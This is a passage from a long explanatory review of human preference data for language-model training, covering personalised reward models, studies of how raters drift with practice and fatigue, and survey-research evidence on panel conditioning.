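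Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variance to correct the training of a language model. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary training favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate. An exact method exists if every type of user labels every comparison, but it learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, no method of the same kind can learn from comparisons on which types disagree.

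One proposal is to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the scores. Personalised reward models can therefore be useful even to a developer who plans to release one model for everybody.

### How a reward model learns one rater's preferences

Fitting a whole reward model to one person would take far more labels than anyone gives. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a few scores that all raters share and weights them differently for each rater. The method has five steps.

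1. An existing reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers.
2. A shared layer condenses the list into a few basic scores. Training determines what these scores measure, and nobody names them in advance.
3. Each rater has one weight for each basic score. The rater's personal score for a response is the weighted sum.
4. Training adjusts the shared layer and everyone's weights together, so that each rater's personal scores make that rater's own choices likely under the Bradley–Terry formula.
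5. When a new rater arrives, the developer keeps the shared layer fixed and fits only the new weights.

Suppose there are two basic scores, which happen to track detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth. A rater with weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth gives A a personal score of 1.6 and B a score of 0.2, so the model predicts an 80% chance that this rater chooses A. If the weights are reversed, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.8, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 40%. If this second rater keeps choosing warmer responses, training moves more weight to warmth, which changes the predictions for prompts the rater has never seen.

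The rater only has to choose between responses and, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out for a similar model, doesn't need to be able to explain their criteria. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same division to changes inside the reward model. One shared matrix sets the directions in which the model can change, and a small matrix for each rater sets how far it moves along them.

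### How sharing reduces the labels each rater must give

Using shared scores leaves less to learn about each rater. Eldagla and colleagues used a reward model that represents each response with 4,096 numbers. Learning a separate direction for each of 1,000 raters would mean estimating about 4.1 million values. Learning eight shared scores means estimating roughly 41,000, made up of about 33,000 shared values and eight weights per rater.

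*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) works out how many comparisons such sharing saves. In its theory, each item has d features, and each rater prefers items close to their own ideal combination of features. All raters share a rule for measuring closeness, which says how much each feature and each pair of features matters. This rule has d(d + 1)/2 unknown values, and each rater's ideal has d.

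With ten features, a single rater would have to supply all 65 values, 55 for the shared rule and ten for the ideal. If 100 raters divide the work of learning the rule, each needs about 11 comparisons on average. With d features, sharing the work this way reduces the number of comparisons per rater from the order of d² to the order of d. These counts assume that each comparison measures perfectly how much closer one item is than another. Ordinary choices are noisy and show only which item is closer, so more of them are needed.

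Even with sharing, each rater must answer at least d different comparisons, because other people's answers don't show where that rater's ideal lies. Repeating a comparison makes that answer more reliable but provides no information about the other features. Three votes from one visitor can help estimate the shared rule, but they can't locate that visitor's ideal across ten features.

Tests on real preference data have been less encouraging than the theory. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe improved predictions for new users, but Eldagla and colleagues obtained lower accuracies with it and, after corresponding with its authors, attribute the difference to a bug in the original data preparation. When Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on Community Alignment, it memorised the training labels, predicting 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of new ones, about three points fewer than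 the reward model it started from.

Part of LoRe's difficulty is that its weights can't be negative. If one rater likes long answers and another dislikes them, the model needs two opposite basic scores to represent both raters. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights. With a single basic score, their method reached 89% accuracy on artificial raters with opposing tastes, while LoRe stayed at chance.

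Even the improved method gained nothing from personalising predictions for real raters. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights for 60 new raters from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each, and these were never more accurate than the population's average weights. With five comparisons, they were 1.2 percentage points less accurate because they fitted noise. Restricting the analysis to raters with at least 250 comparisons did not produce a gain either. For ordinary chatbot comparisons, using a short personal history may be worse than using none unless the method pulls the personal weights strongly towards the average.

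### Nineteen researchers over five weeks

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) found personal history more useful in *DRACULA*, their study of a tool that writes reports on scientific papers. They hired 20 computer-science researchers through Upwork and removed one who had reused explanations. The other 19 worked for about 450 hours over five weeks, choosing research questions that interested them. For each question, the system proposed about eight ways to shape the report, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining ideas with analogies. The researchers ticked the ones they wanted and explained their choices, giving 8,103 yes-or-no selections. They then read the finished reports and made 5,230 judgements of whether the system had carried out their choices well.

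Balepur and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could predict later selections from earlier ones. They measured success with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying the actions people selected and those they rejected. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.497.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| How often the user selects actions | 0.592 |
| Equally many examples, drawn from all users | 0.600 |
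| Five rules that the user wrote | 0.603 |
| 1,000 examples from all users | 0.614 |
| Five rules that GPT-5 inferred from the user's selections | 0.631 |
| 50 random examples from the user's own history | 0.641 |
| The user's full selection history | 0.683 |

Using each person's full history, about 315 selections on average, gave a score of 0.683, compared with 0.600 for the same number of examples from all users. The gain therefore came from using the person's own examples. Differences in how often people selected items don't fully explain it, since selection rates alone scored 0.592. People's past choices also predicted their later choices better than the rules they wrote about their own preferences.

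A long history may contain more than the model needs. The score was 0.685 when GPT-5 first picked out the ten past selections most relevant to each new one. A developer would still have to collect the longer history, because nobody knows in advance which ten will be relevant.

Five months later, 18 of the researchers made their selections again for four of their original questions. Their new choices predicted their original ones about as well as GPT-5 did, with an F1 of 0.672 versus 0.664 on the same items. A better predictor could score higher than both, because the later answers are noisy too and some preferences had changed. One researcher had wanted a report on fall detection to begin with definitions because other people would read it, but later imagined being its only reader and no longer wanted them.

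Individual researchers' consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Each person repeated only about 32 selections, so part of this range is due to chance. GPT-5 fell furthest short of the most consistent researchers, whose preferences were stable but apparently hard to infer from their history.

In a follow-up, Balepur and colleagues used the researchers' past selections to generate new suggestions. The researchers selected 85.7% of these, compared with 81.7% of suggestions based only on the question and 68.2% of those based on papers they had picked to represent their interests. The four-point advantage over question-only suggestions is small, and the margins of error overlap.

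These results are compatible with the lack of any gain in Community Alignment. The researchers were choosing what a report on their own question should contain, a choice that depends on their field and purpose, whereas Community Alignment raters compared general chatbot answers. A person's history also includes their usual topics, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the subject. GPT-5 also read the full text of past choices, whereas Eldagla and colleagues could detect only preferences that can be expressed as a weighted sum of an existing reward model's features.

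### Personalised models two years later

PRISM-X tested personalisation by asking the original raters to judge the finished models. Kirk and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained two versions on the 2023 PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a short code for each person, a weighted mixture of components shared by all participants, much like the basic scores in LoRe. The study also included the Llama model without this training and a version that received a written description of the user.

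The 530 returning participants were demographically fairly similar to the original sample of 1,500. Women made up 50% of them, compared with 48% originally, and 63% were white, compared with 65%. But 15% were aged 18 to 24, down from 20%, and they were born in 52 countries, down from 75. Their preferences may still differ from those of the participants who didn't return, which researchers could check by comparing the two groups' 2023 ratings.

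Each participant wrote an opening prompt on each of four subjects and chose the best of four responses without knowing which model was which. They then talked with all four models and rated the conversations out of 100.

| Model | Chosen first after one response | Rating compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on personal and shared preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
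| Untrained | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The model trained on pooled preferences had about three quarters of the personalised model's ratings advantage over the untrained model. The remaining 1.5-point gap between the two trained models was statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversations. The trained models also wrote longer answers, and an extra 100 characters in the opening response was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. The personalised model still had a significant advantage over the untrained one after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

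The benefit may have been small for several reasons. Most participants had supplied only a few dozen ratings, all from a short period two years earlier. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly, because their prompts reveal their interests. Finally, the outcome measures were noisy, since participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations, given within minutes of each other, agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time.

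Changed preferences are a less obvious explanation. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their views. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to endorse their own words when they see them again, and 47% edited the text when invited to. People whose general principles are stable may also still change their choices between particular responses.

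### People who are not on the panel

Long rating histories reflect the preferences of the raters who gave them. If nobody on a panel cares whether a chatbot addresses them formally, probably none of the basic scores will measure formality. A new user who does care will then get a mixture of other people's tastes, no matter how many labels they provide, until the developer retrains the shared layer with raters who also care about formality.

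Small panels miss whole groups by chance. A group that makes up 5% of the population is absent from 38% of random samples of 19 people, 13% of samples of 40, and almost no samples of 300. A group that makes up 1% is still absent from about 5% of samples of 300. When a panel includes only one or two members of a group, the developer can't tell which of their preferences the group shares and which are their own.

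If a study recruits nobody from a group, collecting more answers from its raters won't show what that group wants. All 19 people in Balepur and colleagues' study were computer scientists, so another five weeks with them wouldn't show what biologists want from a report. None of the 530 people in Kirk and colleagues' follow-up reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan or Nigeria, which together have over 40% of the world's population.

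Even if a developer knows a random panel's preferences perfectly, the panel may be too small to show which option is better on average. In the 70–30 example, B is better by 0.02 on average, but the panel's result depends on how many of B's strong supporters it includes. With the exact utilities of 300 randomly chosen people, the panel's average would still favour A nearly three times in ten. Reducing that risk to about 2% would take roughly 4,100 people.

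## How raters change with practice and fatigue

Collecting a long record of one person's choices takes weeks, and the person may change during that time. By week six, a rater knows the instructions better than in week one but may also be bored. If a panel chooses the longer response 60% of the time at the start of a project and 55% at the end, the raters may have become more skilled, absorbed the instructions, grown tired or stopped trying.

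### Four changes and the traces they leave

As raters learn the task, they get better at judgments that have a right answer, such as spotting a false statement. They also adopt the project's standard on questions that have no right answer, such as how far a warm tone makes up for a small omission. Tiredness builds up within a session and goes away with rest. Effort can also decline over weeks as raters find out how little care the project will accept, and rest doesn't restore it.

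| Change | Speed | Agreement between raters | Runs of identical answers | Hidden repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Rises quickly, then levels off | Rises, including with outside experts | Stay the same | Raters correct early mistakes, then become more consistent |
| Adopting the project's standard | Rises a little | Rises within the project but not with outsiders | Stay the same | Many raters change the same answers in the same direction |
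| Tiring within a session | Becomes erratic, then recovers after a break | Falls late in the session | Lengthen late in the session | Answers given late in a session change more, in both directions |
| Losing effort over weeks | Keeps rising, with or without breaks | Falls from week to week | Lengthen throughout the session | Answers change more each week, in both directions |

Speed is the least informative measure, because skilled and careless raters both get faster. Runs of identical answers need a baseline, because careful raters sometimes produce them too. If answers come in random order, the average run length is about 1/(1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. When responses are randomly assigned to left and right, a careful rater chooses left about half the time and has runs averaging two answers. Someone who clicks left 80% of the time has runs averaging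 about three.

Moderate carelessness barely lowers agreement rates. If each rater picks the more popular response 80% of the time, two raters agree on 68% of items. If everyone then starts clicking at random on a fifth of the items, agreement falls only to 62%. To detect that drop reliably, a project would need roughly 850 pairs of answers from before the change and as many from after it.

Some shortcuts are harder to detect. A rater who stops reading and always picks the longer response still produces an ordinary sequence of left and right choices, agrees with others who do the same, and gives the same answer to every hidden repeat. A project can catch this by including comparisons in which the shorter response is plainly better.

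### Twenty-five raters, before and after

For *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz and colleagues had 25 people label AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten of the raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each dialogue contained, and described its likely consequences in their own words. Each person labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the first 30 again in the fourth week.

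The raters' average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes in the first week to 5.9 in the fourth. They also sped up on the new dialogues in between, so familiarity with the repeated texts can't be the whole explanation.

Agreement changed much less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. The overall change was not statistically significant. Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442, and they kept an average of 65% of their labels for a technique. The most common change was from "liking", a broad category, to the more specific "labeling", which raters used 46% more often by the end than at the start. Random slips would not favour one direction so strongly, so the raters had probably come to apply the project's definitions differently.

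The experts also wrote more, naming 3.3 consequences per dialogue in the last round, up from 2.3 in the first, while the non-experts' average hardly changed. If the experts had been losing interest, they would probably have written less. But the raters' scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 51 to 61, and they rated their own performance lower, even though they reported more confidence elsewhere. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learners become more aware of their mistakes. Four weeks of demanding work could also have tired the raters.

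To see whether the later labels were better, the researchers taught AI models with each set separately. They scored each model by taking the number of techniques listed by both the model and the raters and dividing it by the number listed by either. With 30 labeled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.5214 using the first-week labels and 0.5363 using the last-week labels, a gain of 0.0149. The gain was only 0.0011 with three examples, and 0.0069 when the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model. For these results, they counted a technique as present if at least three of five raters had marked it. With a threshold of two raters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

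Even the largest gain may not reflect greater accuracy. The same 25 people produced the test labels in weeks two and three, after a group session in which the researchers answered questions about the task. The first-week labels were made before that session, while the last-week labels may simply have followed the same standard as the test labels.

The study also had no control group without practice. Everyone did the main work and the researchers held the session for the whole group, so the results can't separate the effects of practice, the session and seeing the same dialogues twice. A group that attended the session and labeled the 30 dialogues twice, with no other dialogues in between, would have helped isolate the effect of practice.

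### Two raters who seemed to converge

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). The two raters appear to have moved away from their old standards towards a new, shared one.

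Much of this probably comes from how the researchers picked the texts. They chose 220 of the 250 because one person's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those extreme scores must have been accidents, such as misreadings, which are unlikely to recur on the same text. Agreement on such texts therefore tends to rise the second time even if nobody's standard has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. The same two people's first scores had a correlation of 0.627 across all 1,000 texts, so 0.678 may be little more than a return to their usual level of agreement. The accidents also lower each person's correlation with their own earlier scores.

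A fourth rater's scores suggest that regression to the mean isn't the full explanation. She scored all 1,000 texts around the time of the second round, and across the full set her scores correlated at 0.627 or higher with those of each original rater. On the 250 difficult texts, however, her scores correlated at only 0.420 and 0.403 with the two returning raters' new scores. The returning raters' scores on these texts therefore had something in common that hers lacked.

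One possible reason is that the returning raters saw the difficult texts together in one batch, whereas she saw them among many ordinary ones. One returning rater said that after several subjective texts in a row, they had perhaps begun to look for signs of objectivity and to score the next texts lower. The preceding items may therefore shift a rater's standard within an afternoon, without any learning or tiredness. Preference raters could be affected in the same way, for example when they judge a plain answer after several excellent ones.

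### Stable quality across nine million labels

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for fatigue in about nine million pieces of work from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. Collection lasted nine months for the descriptions and three months for the other two tasks. The researchers followed everyone who completed at least 100 batches, which took five to seven hours.

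| Task | People followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the time per check fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. For people who checked answers, accuracy meant agreement with the majority of three workers, so a drift shared by everyone could have gone unnoticed. But when new workers rechecked 15,000 items six months later, they reached the same majority verdict 99.3% of the time, which is good evidence against a shared drift on factual questions.

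The writing did become more repetitive. In the photograph descriptions, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, and in the questions it fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. About 7% of the people describing photographs and 2% of those writing questions settled into stock sentences that suited almost any picture. These sentences were true, so they passed the accuracy checks. Preference raters can also settle into a habit, such as favouring bullet points, but a project has much less to inspect in their clicks than in written sentences.

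Hata and colleagues also tested whether people work only as carefully as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a required accuracy of either 96% or 70%, and showed only some of them their current rating. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 96% in all four groups, and the requirement did not significantly affect it. The requirement did affect who stayed. Among the 267 people who faced the strict requirement and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%. Under the lenient requirement, almost everyone continued.

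A short trial may be enough to predict a rater's later accuracy on questions with right answers. Among people who completed at least 200 batches of questions and answers, each person's average accuracy on their first five batches predicted their accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points. A guess based on everyone's average was within 6.9 points.

### Falling agreement among three students

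The results were less reassuring in a much smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). After a training round, three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in seven batches. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that corrects for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means that two raters gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

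Runs of identical labels also got longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe this as labeling on autopilot, but a change in the mix of labels might explain much of it. Labels in random order, in the proportions of the finished dataset, would form runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. A student who had come to label 60% of tweets neutral could average about 1.85 while still reading every tweet.

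The students' increase in speed is more consistent with learning than with carelessness. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. Most of this drop came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high, and speed had levelled off before agreement fell most sharply. The students spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

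The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within one minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students who worked at the same time had similar energy and interpretations. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may also have sat together and talked about the tweets, which would make the 0.98 artificially high and the 0.65 closer to what independent raters produce.

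The timing of the labels also changed across batches. In the first two batches, the three labels for a tweet were less than a day apart on average, but in the seventh they were more than 20 days apart. The fifth batch, where agreement fell most, coincided with university deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Weeks of labeling, exam pressure and longer gaps between labels could each have lowered agreement, and the study can't separate their effects.

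### How both results could be right

Most of the photograph tasks had answers other people could check, such as whether a zebra has stripes. The students often had to decide whether a tweet was negative or only reported something bad. Of roughly 2,000 disagreements between pairs of students, 1,448 were between negative and neutral. Raters can keep answering factual questions correctly while their standard for judgments like this shifts. Choosing between two competent chatbot responses is usually more like the sentiment task, while choosing between a correct response and a false one is more like the photograph tasks.

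The photograph workers could also quit at any time. The analysis covered only 5% of the people who checked answers and 25% of those who described photographs, and it left out anyone who grew tired or careless after 60 batches. The people who remained could stop before tiredness affected their work. The three students stayed to the end, and the project had nobody to replace them. A standing panel whose members signed up for a fixed number of weeks is more like the students in this respect, while regular visitors to an open voting site are more like the photograph workers.

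Neither comparison over time came from an experiment. Hata and colleagues randomised the accuracy requirement but not how long people worked, and the students' later batches differed from the earlier ones in other ways besides the raters' experience. With only three raters, a change in one person's ratings can also affect agreement a lot, because each person belongs to two of the three pairs used to calculate it. The photograph data are strong evidence that months of work need not reduce accuracy on questions with checkable answers. The sentiment data show that agreement can fall a long way during a project, but not that fatigue caused the drop.

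### Tiring within one session

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about shorter periods. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five task layouts for labeling up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In two of the layouts, people answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other.

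In a study by Kern and colleagues, people called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Models were also worse at predicting the offensive-language labels from the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the later labels less reliable, but prediction of the hate-speech labels did not get worse in the same way. Contrast could also explain the drop in offensive labels, since people who have just looked for hate speech in 50 tweets may find a merely rude one mild by comparison. Because the order was randomly assigned, we can tell that it mattered, but not whether tiredness or contrast was responsible.

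Direct evidence from preference labels is scarce. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a study in which three groups of five people compared responses, each group using a different method. The study's quality measure fell by 0.08 an hour in the group that picked a winner, 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and 0.03 in the group that used the study's own method, which also records hesitation. With five people per group, one or two individuals could account for these differences. The raters also had regular calibration sessions, which may have limited any decline.

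Timing records give only limited evidence of whether raters tire. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tracked raters' pace for signs of fatigue as they rated 60 pairs of stories, each story about 500 words long. The median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across raters. The researchers kept the data of one unusually fast rater, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but a rater who skimmed every story from the start would also have one.

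### Checking for drift with hidden repeats

Two researchers used hidden repeats to check their own judgement in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI has affected scientific writing. They read 1,000 passages containing the phrase "rather than" and marked each use as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers the passages came from. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 early passages came back later under new identifiers.

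One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated passages, and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest drift, since the agreement rate of 61 out of 80 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The repeats also could not explain the largest shift, which occurred between batches. The second researcher found 5.6% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, and the rate was flat within each batch. Because each passage was repeated only within its own batch, the repeats could not show whether the researcher had become stricter or the second batch contained more annoying passages. Measuring change between weeks requires repeating items from earlier weeks.

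The first researcher thought they had become more sensitive to the phrase, but they marked almost the same share of 2026 uses as annoying in both batches, 11.5% and 11.6%. People's impressions of how they have changed are therefore a poor substitute for having them rate the same items again. Still, this researcher marked none of 143 uses from 2019 papers as annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second, so their sensitivity may have changed slightly.

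### Distress as a possible shared shift

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distressing work pushes many raters towards emotionally validating answers at the same time, but they have no data on this yet. They expect raters under strain to prefer immediate comfort to responses that move on to practical advice. The strain could come from distressing conversations in the preference data or from other work the same people do for the same vendor, such as content moderation.

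Their argument about averaging needs only a simple formula. Let p₀ be the usual chance that raters choose the comforting response, f the share of labels that come from distressed raters, and δ the amount by which distress raises that chance. The observed share is then

p₀ + fδ.

Suppose raters who aren't distressed choose the comforting response 50% of the time, and distress raises that rate by 15 percentage points. If a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, the overall rate is 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of that 53% more precise. The shift can occur even if raters don't influence one another, as long as distress pushes most of them in the same direction.

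Agreement checks would miss such a shift, because in this example the rate at which two raters agree rises only from 50.0% to 50.2%. Held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal it either. The shift adds about 0.12 to the reward model's score gap. At the illustrative penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, that would more than triple the odds of the comforting response in an ideally optimised model.

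Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating responses will grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen, and that the effect will be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness. Their hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after researchers allowed for changes in topic, model and instructions. A developer with rater identities and time stamps could look for the predicted pattern now. A controlled experiment would be more convincing, but it would expose people to stress and so need ethical review.

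The proposed pilot would not settle the question, because it compares the emotional style of three versions of one open model, and companies may choose a warm style deliberately. Fresh raters who give five labels each would have little time to become distressed by the project, but some may arrive already distressed from moderation work, so replacing a panel with newcomers would not necessarily remove the problem.

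### Practised raters and ordinary users

These studies suggest that practice improves raters' speed more than their accuracy. Raters got faster in all three studies that measured speed over weeks. On the photograph tasks, many people improved briefly over the first few batches, but accuracy otherwise stayed flat. Markiewicz and colleagues' later labels improved AI models only slightly. All of this evidence comes from labeling dialogues, tweets and photographs. It is consistent with Lambert's account of preference-data contracts, in which buyers expect to discard much of the early data. However, a buyer may discard early labels because they don't yet follow the project's standard, not because they are wrong.

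Practice can also change the reaction that a project is meant to record. In interviews after Markiewicz and colleagues' study, raters described treating irony as manipulation and looking for hidden motives in remarks they had first considered neutral. All five people interviewed had become more critical of AI-written text. This change may help a project that trains a manipulation detector, but it biases the results of one that measures how ordinary readers respond to a message. Survey researchers would call this bias panel conditioning.

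Zamaraeva and colleagues also analysed preference labels, which suggest why a first reaction may differ from a later one. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human comparisons between AI responses, responses containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen, respectively, after adjusting for length. But the two researchers found roughly one in ten uses in 2026 papers annoying, and those papers use the phrase eight times on average. The phrase may seem careful in a single response but become tiresome with repetition, which a rater who sees only two responses has no chance to notice. The two results come from different people reading different kinds of text, so they don't show that anyone's taste changed.

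First reactions are therefore worth collecting only for some purposes. Someone asking a chatbot a medical question for the first time resembles a fresh rater, while someone who uses it every day has seen its stock phrases hundreds of times and may be more like a long-serving rater. The resemblance is limited because daily users don't study a project's instructions or compare two responses side by side, and they usually need the answer for something. A developer could have experienced raters check for factual errors, where a first reaction has little value, and ask both new and returning raters about tone, length and style.

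## What surveys have found about interviewing the same people repeatedly

For decades, statistical agencies have interviewed the same households repeatedly and recorded how many times each has been interviewed. They therefore have far more evidence about panel conditioning, the effect of earlier participation on a person's answers, than exists for preference raters. The best-documented example may be the US unemployment rate, which is lower among people who have been interviewed more often, although economists disagree about how much of the difference is due to conditioning.

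### Why agencies go back to the same people

Agencies use panels mainly to measure change. To find out whether unemployment rose last month, a statistician subtracts one estimate from another, and each contains some chance error from who happened to be in the sample. If each month has a new sample of n people, the two errors are unrelated and their variances add up:

Var(change) = 2σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of answers between people. If the same n people answer both times, part of the error is the same in both months and disappears in the subtraction. With a correlation of ρ between a person's two answers,

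Var(change) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question in each of two months. The population is evenly split, so σ² is 0.25, and the correlation ρ between a person's two answers is 0.8. The standard error of the change is 2.2 percentage points with a new sample each month and 1.0 with the same people. New samples would need 5,000 people each month to match that precision. But the panel measures the average over the two months less precisely, with a standard error of 1.5 points against 1.1, because it contains half as many people.

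For preference labels, ρ rises with the number of labels a rater gives in each session, so bringing back the same raters helps little when each gives only a few. With the invented variances used earlier for the ten-week project, the correlation between a rater's average in one week and their average in the next is 0.19 if they give five labels a week and 0.53 if they give 50. Bringing back the same 300 raters reduces the standard error of a weekly change from 2.0 to 1.8 points with five labels each, and from 1.2 to 0.8 with 50.

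The Current Population Survey (CPS), which produces the official US unemployment rate, is a rotating panel of about 60,000 households. Interviewers contact a household for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight, and return for four more. According to the Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse*, this schedule limits the burden on each household while keeping 75% of the sample the same from one month to the next and 50% from one year to the next. If statisticians measured change by subtracting one month's estimate from the next, a 75% overlap would change the factor 1 − ρ to 1 − 0.75ρ. In practice they use a more elaborate method that also uses last month's answers to improve this month's estimate.

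A government shutdown in 2025 showed how losing some of this overlap makes estimates less precise. Interviewers collected no data in October, but the rotation continued, so the November sample shared only half its households with September's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the resulting change in weighting raised the standard error of the unemployment rate by 6 percent. Together with a low response rate and the two-month gap, this raised the smallest statistically significant change in the unemployment rate from 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points.

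### Lower unemployment at later interviews

Each month's CPS contains eight groups of households, from those at their first interview to those at their eighth. Each group is meant to represent the whole country, so their unemployment rates should differ only by chance. In the first half of 2014, the rate was 7.5% in the first group and 6.1% in the eighth, compared with an official rate of 6.5%. *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) traces this pattern back to 1976. The table gives each group's result as a percentage of the average across groups, with Canada's similar survey for comparison.

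| Interview | US unemployment rate, 1976–1993 | US unemployment rate, 1994–2014 | US number employed, 1994–2014 | Canadian unemployment rate, 1976–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105.8 | 109.2 | 101.0 | 99.8 |
| Second | 100.1 | 104.3 | 100.5 | 99.9 |
| Third | 98.7 | 100.9 | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| Fourth | 101.8 | 98.9 | 100.1 | 100.2 |
| Fifth | 100.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Sixth | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 101.0 |
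| Seventh | 96.2 | 94.9 | 99.4 | – |
| Eighth | 99.6 | 95.1 | 99.6 | – |

Statisticians call such differences rotation group bias. The number of people employed barely varies between interviews, so the American pattern comes mostly from jobless people, who are more often recorded as looking for work at early interviews and as outside the labor force at later ones. *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment* (Ahn and Hamilton, 2019, revised 2021) found much the same pattern in more recent data, with unemployment averaging 6.7% at the first interview and 5.8% at the eighth between July 2001 and December 2020.

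Barbara Bailar described the bias in 1975, using data from 1968 to 1972, and found the highest unemployment at the first and fifth interviews. Her figures also show how a small difference in the questions can look like an effect of experience. Okubo (2026) points out in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* that in 1968 and 1969, interviewers asked people outside the labor force extra questions only at the first and fifth interviews. In those years, the estimated number of unemployed people fell by 15% between the first and second interviews, rose by about 18% between the fourth and fifth, and fell by 12% at the sixth. If a labeling project gave raters a longer form in their first week, the form's effect could likewise be mistaken for an effect of experience.

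Bailar also argued that rotation protects estimates of change. If every month has the same mix of first-time and repeat respondents, a constant bias cancels out when two months are compared. It cancels exactly only if it adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If a survey always records 95% of true unemployment, a rise from 5% to 10% will appear as a rise from 4.75% to 9.5%, which is a quarter of a percentage point too small.

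A standing panel lacks even this protection, because everyone's tenure rises together. If the US had followed a single panel whose answers changed as in the table's unemployment column for 1994–2014, unemployment would have appeared to fall from about 6.7% to 5.8% in sixteen months with no change in the labor market. The estimate of this false improvement would have been very precise, because the same people answered each time.

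### Explanations other than repeated questioning

People at their eighth interview have more experience than people at their first, but they are also a different group because some households have stopped responding. Interviewers usually visit in person for the first and fifth interviews and telephone for the others. The Census Bureau finds that more households fail to respond at those two interviews, possibly because interviewers have a harder time reaching people or winning their trust. It adjusts its estimates for nonresponse, but such adjustments can't fully correct for people who stop answering because they lost their job.

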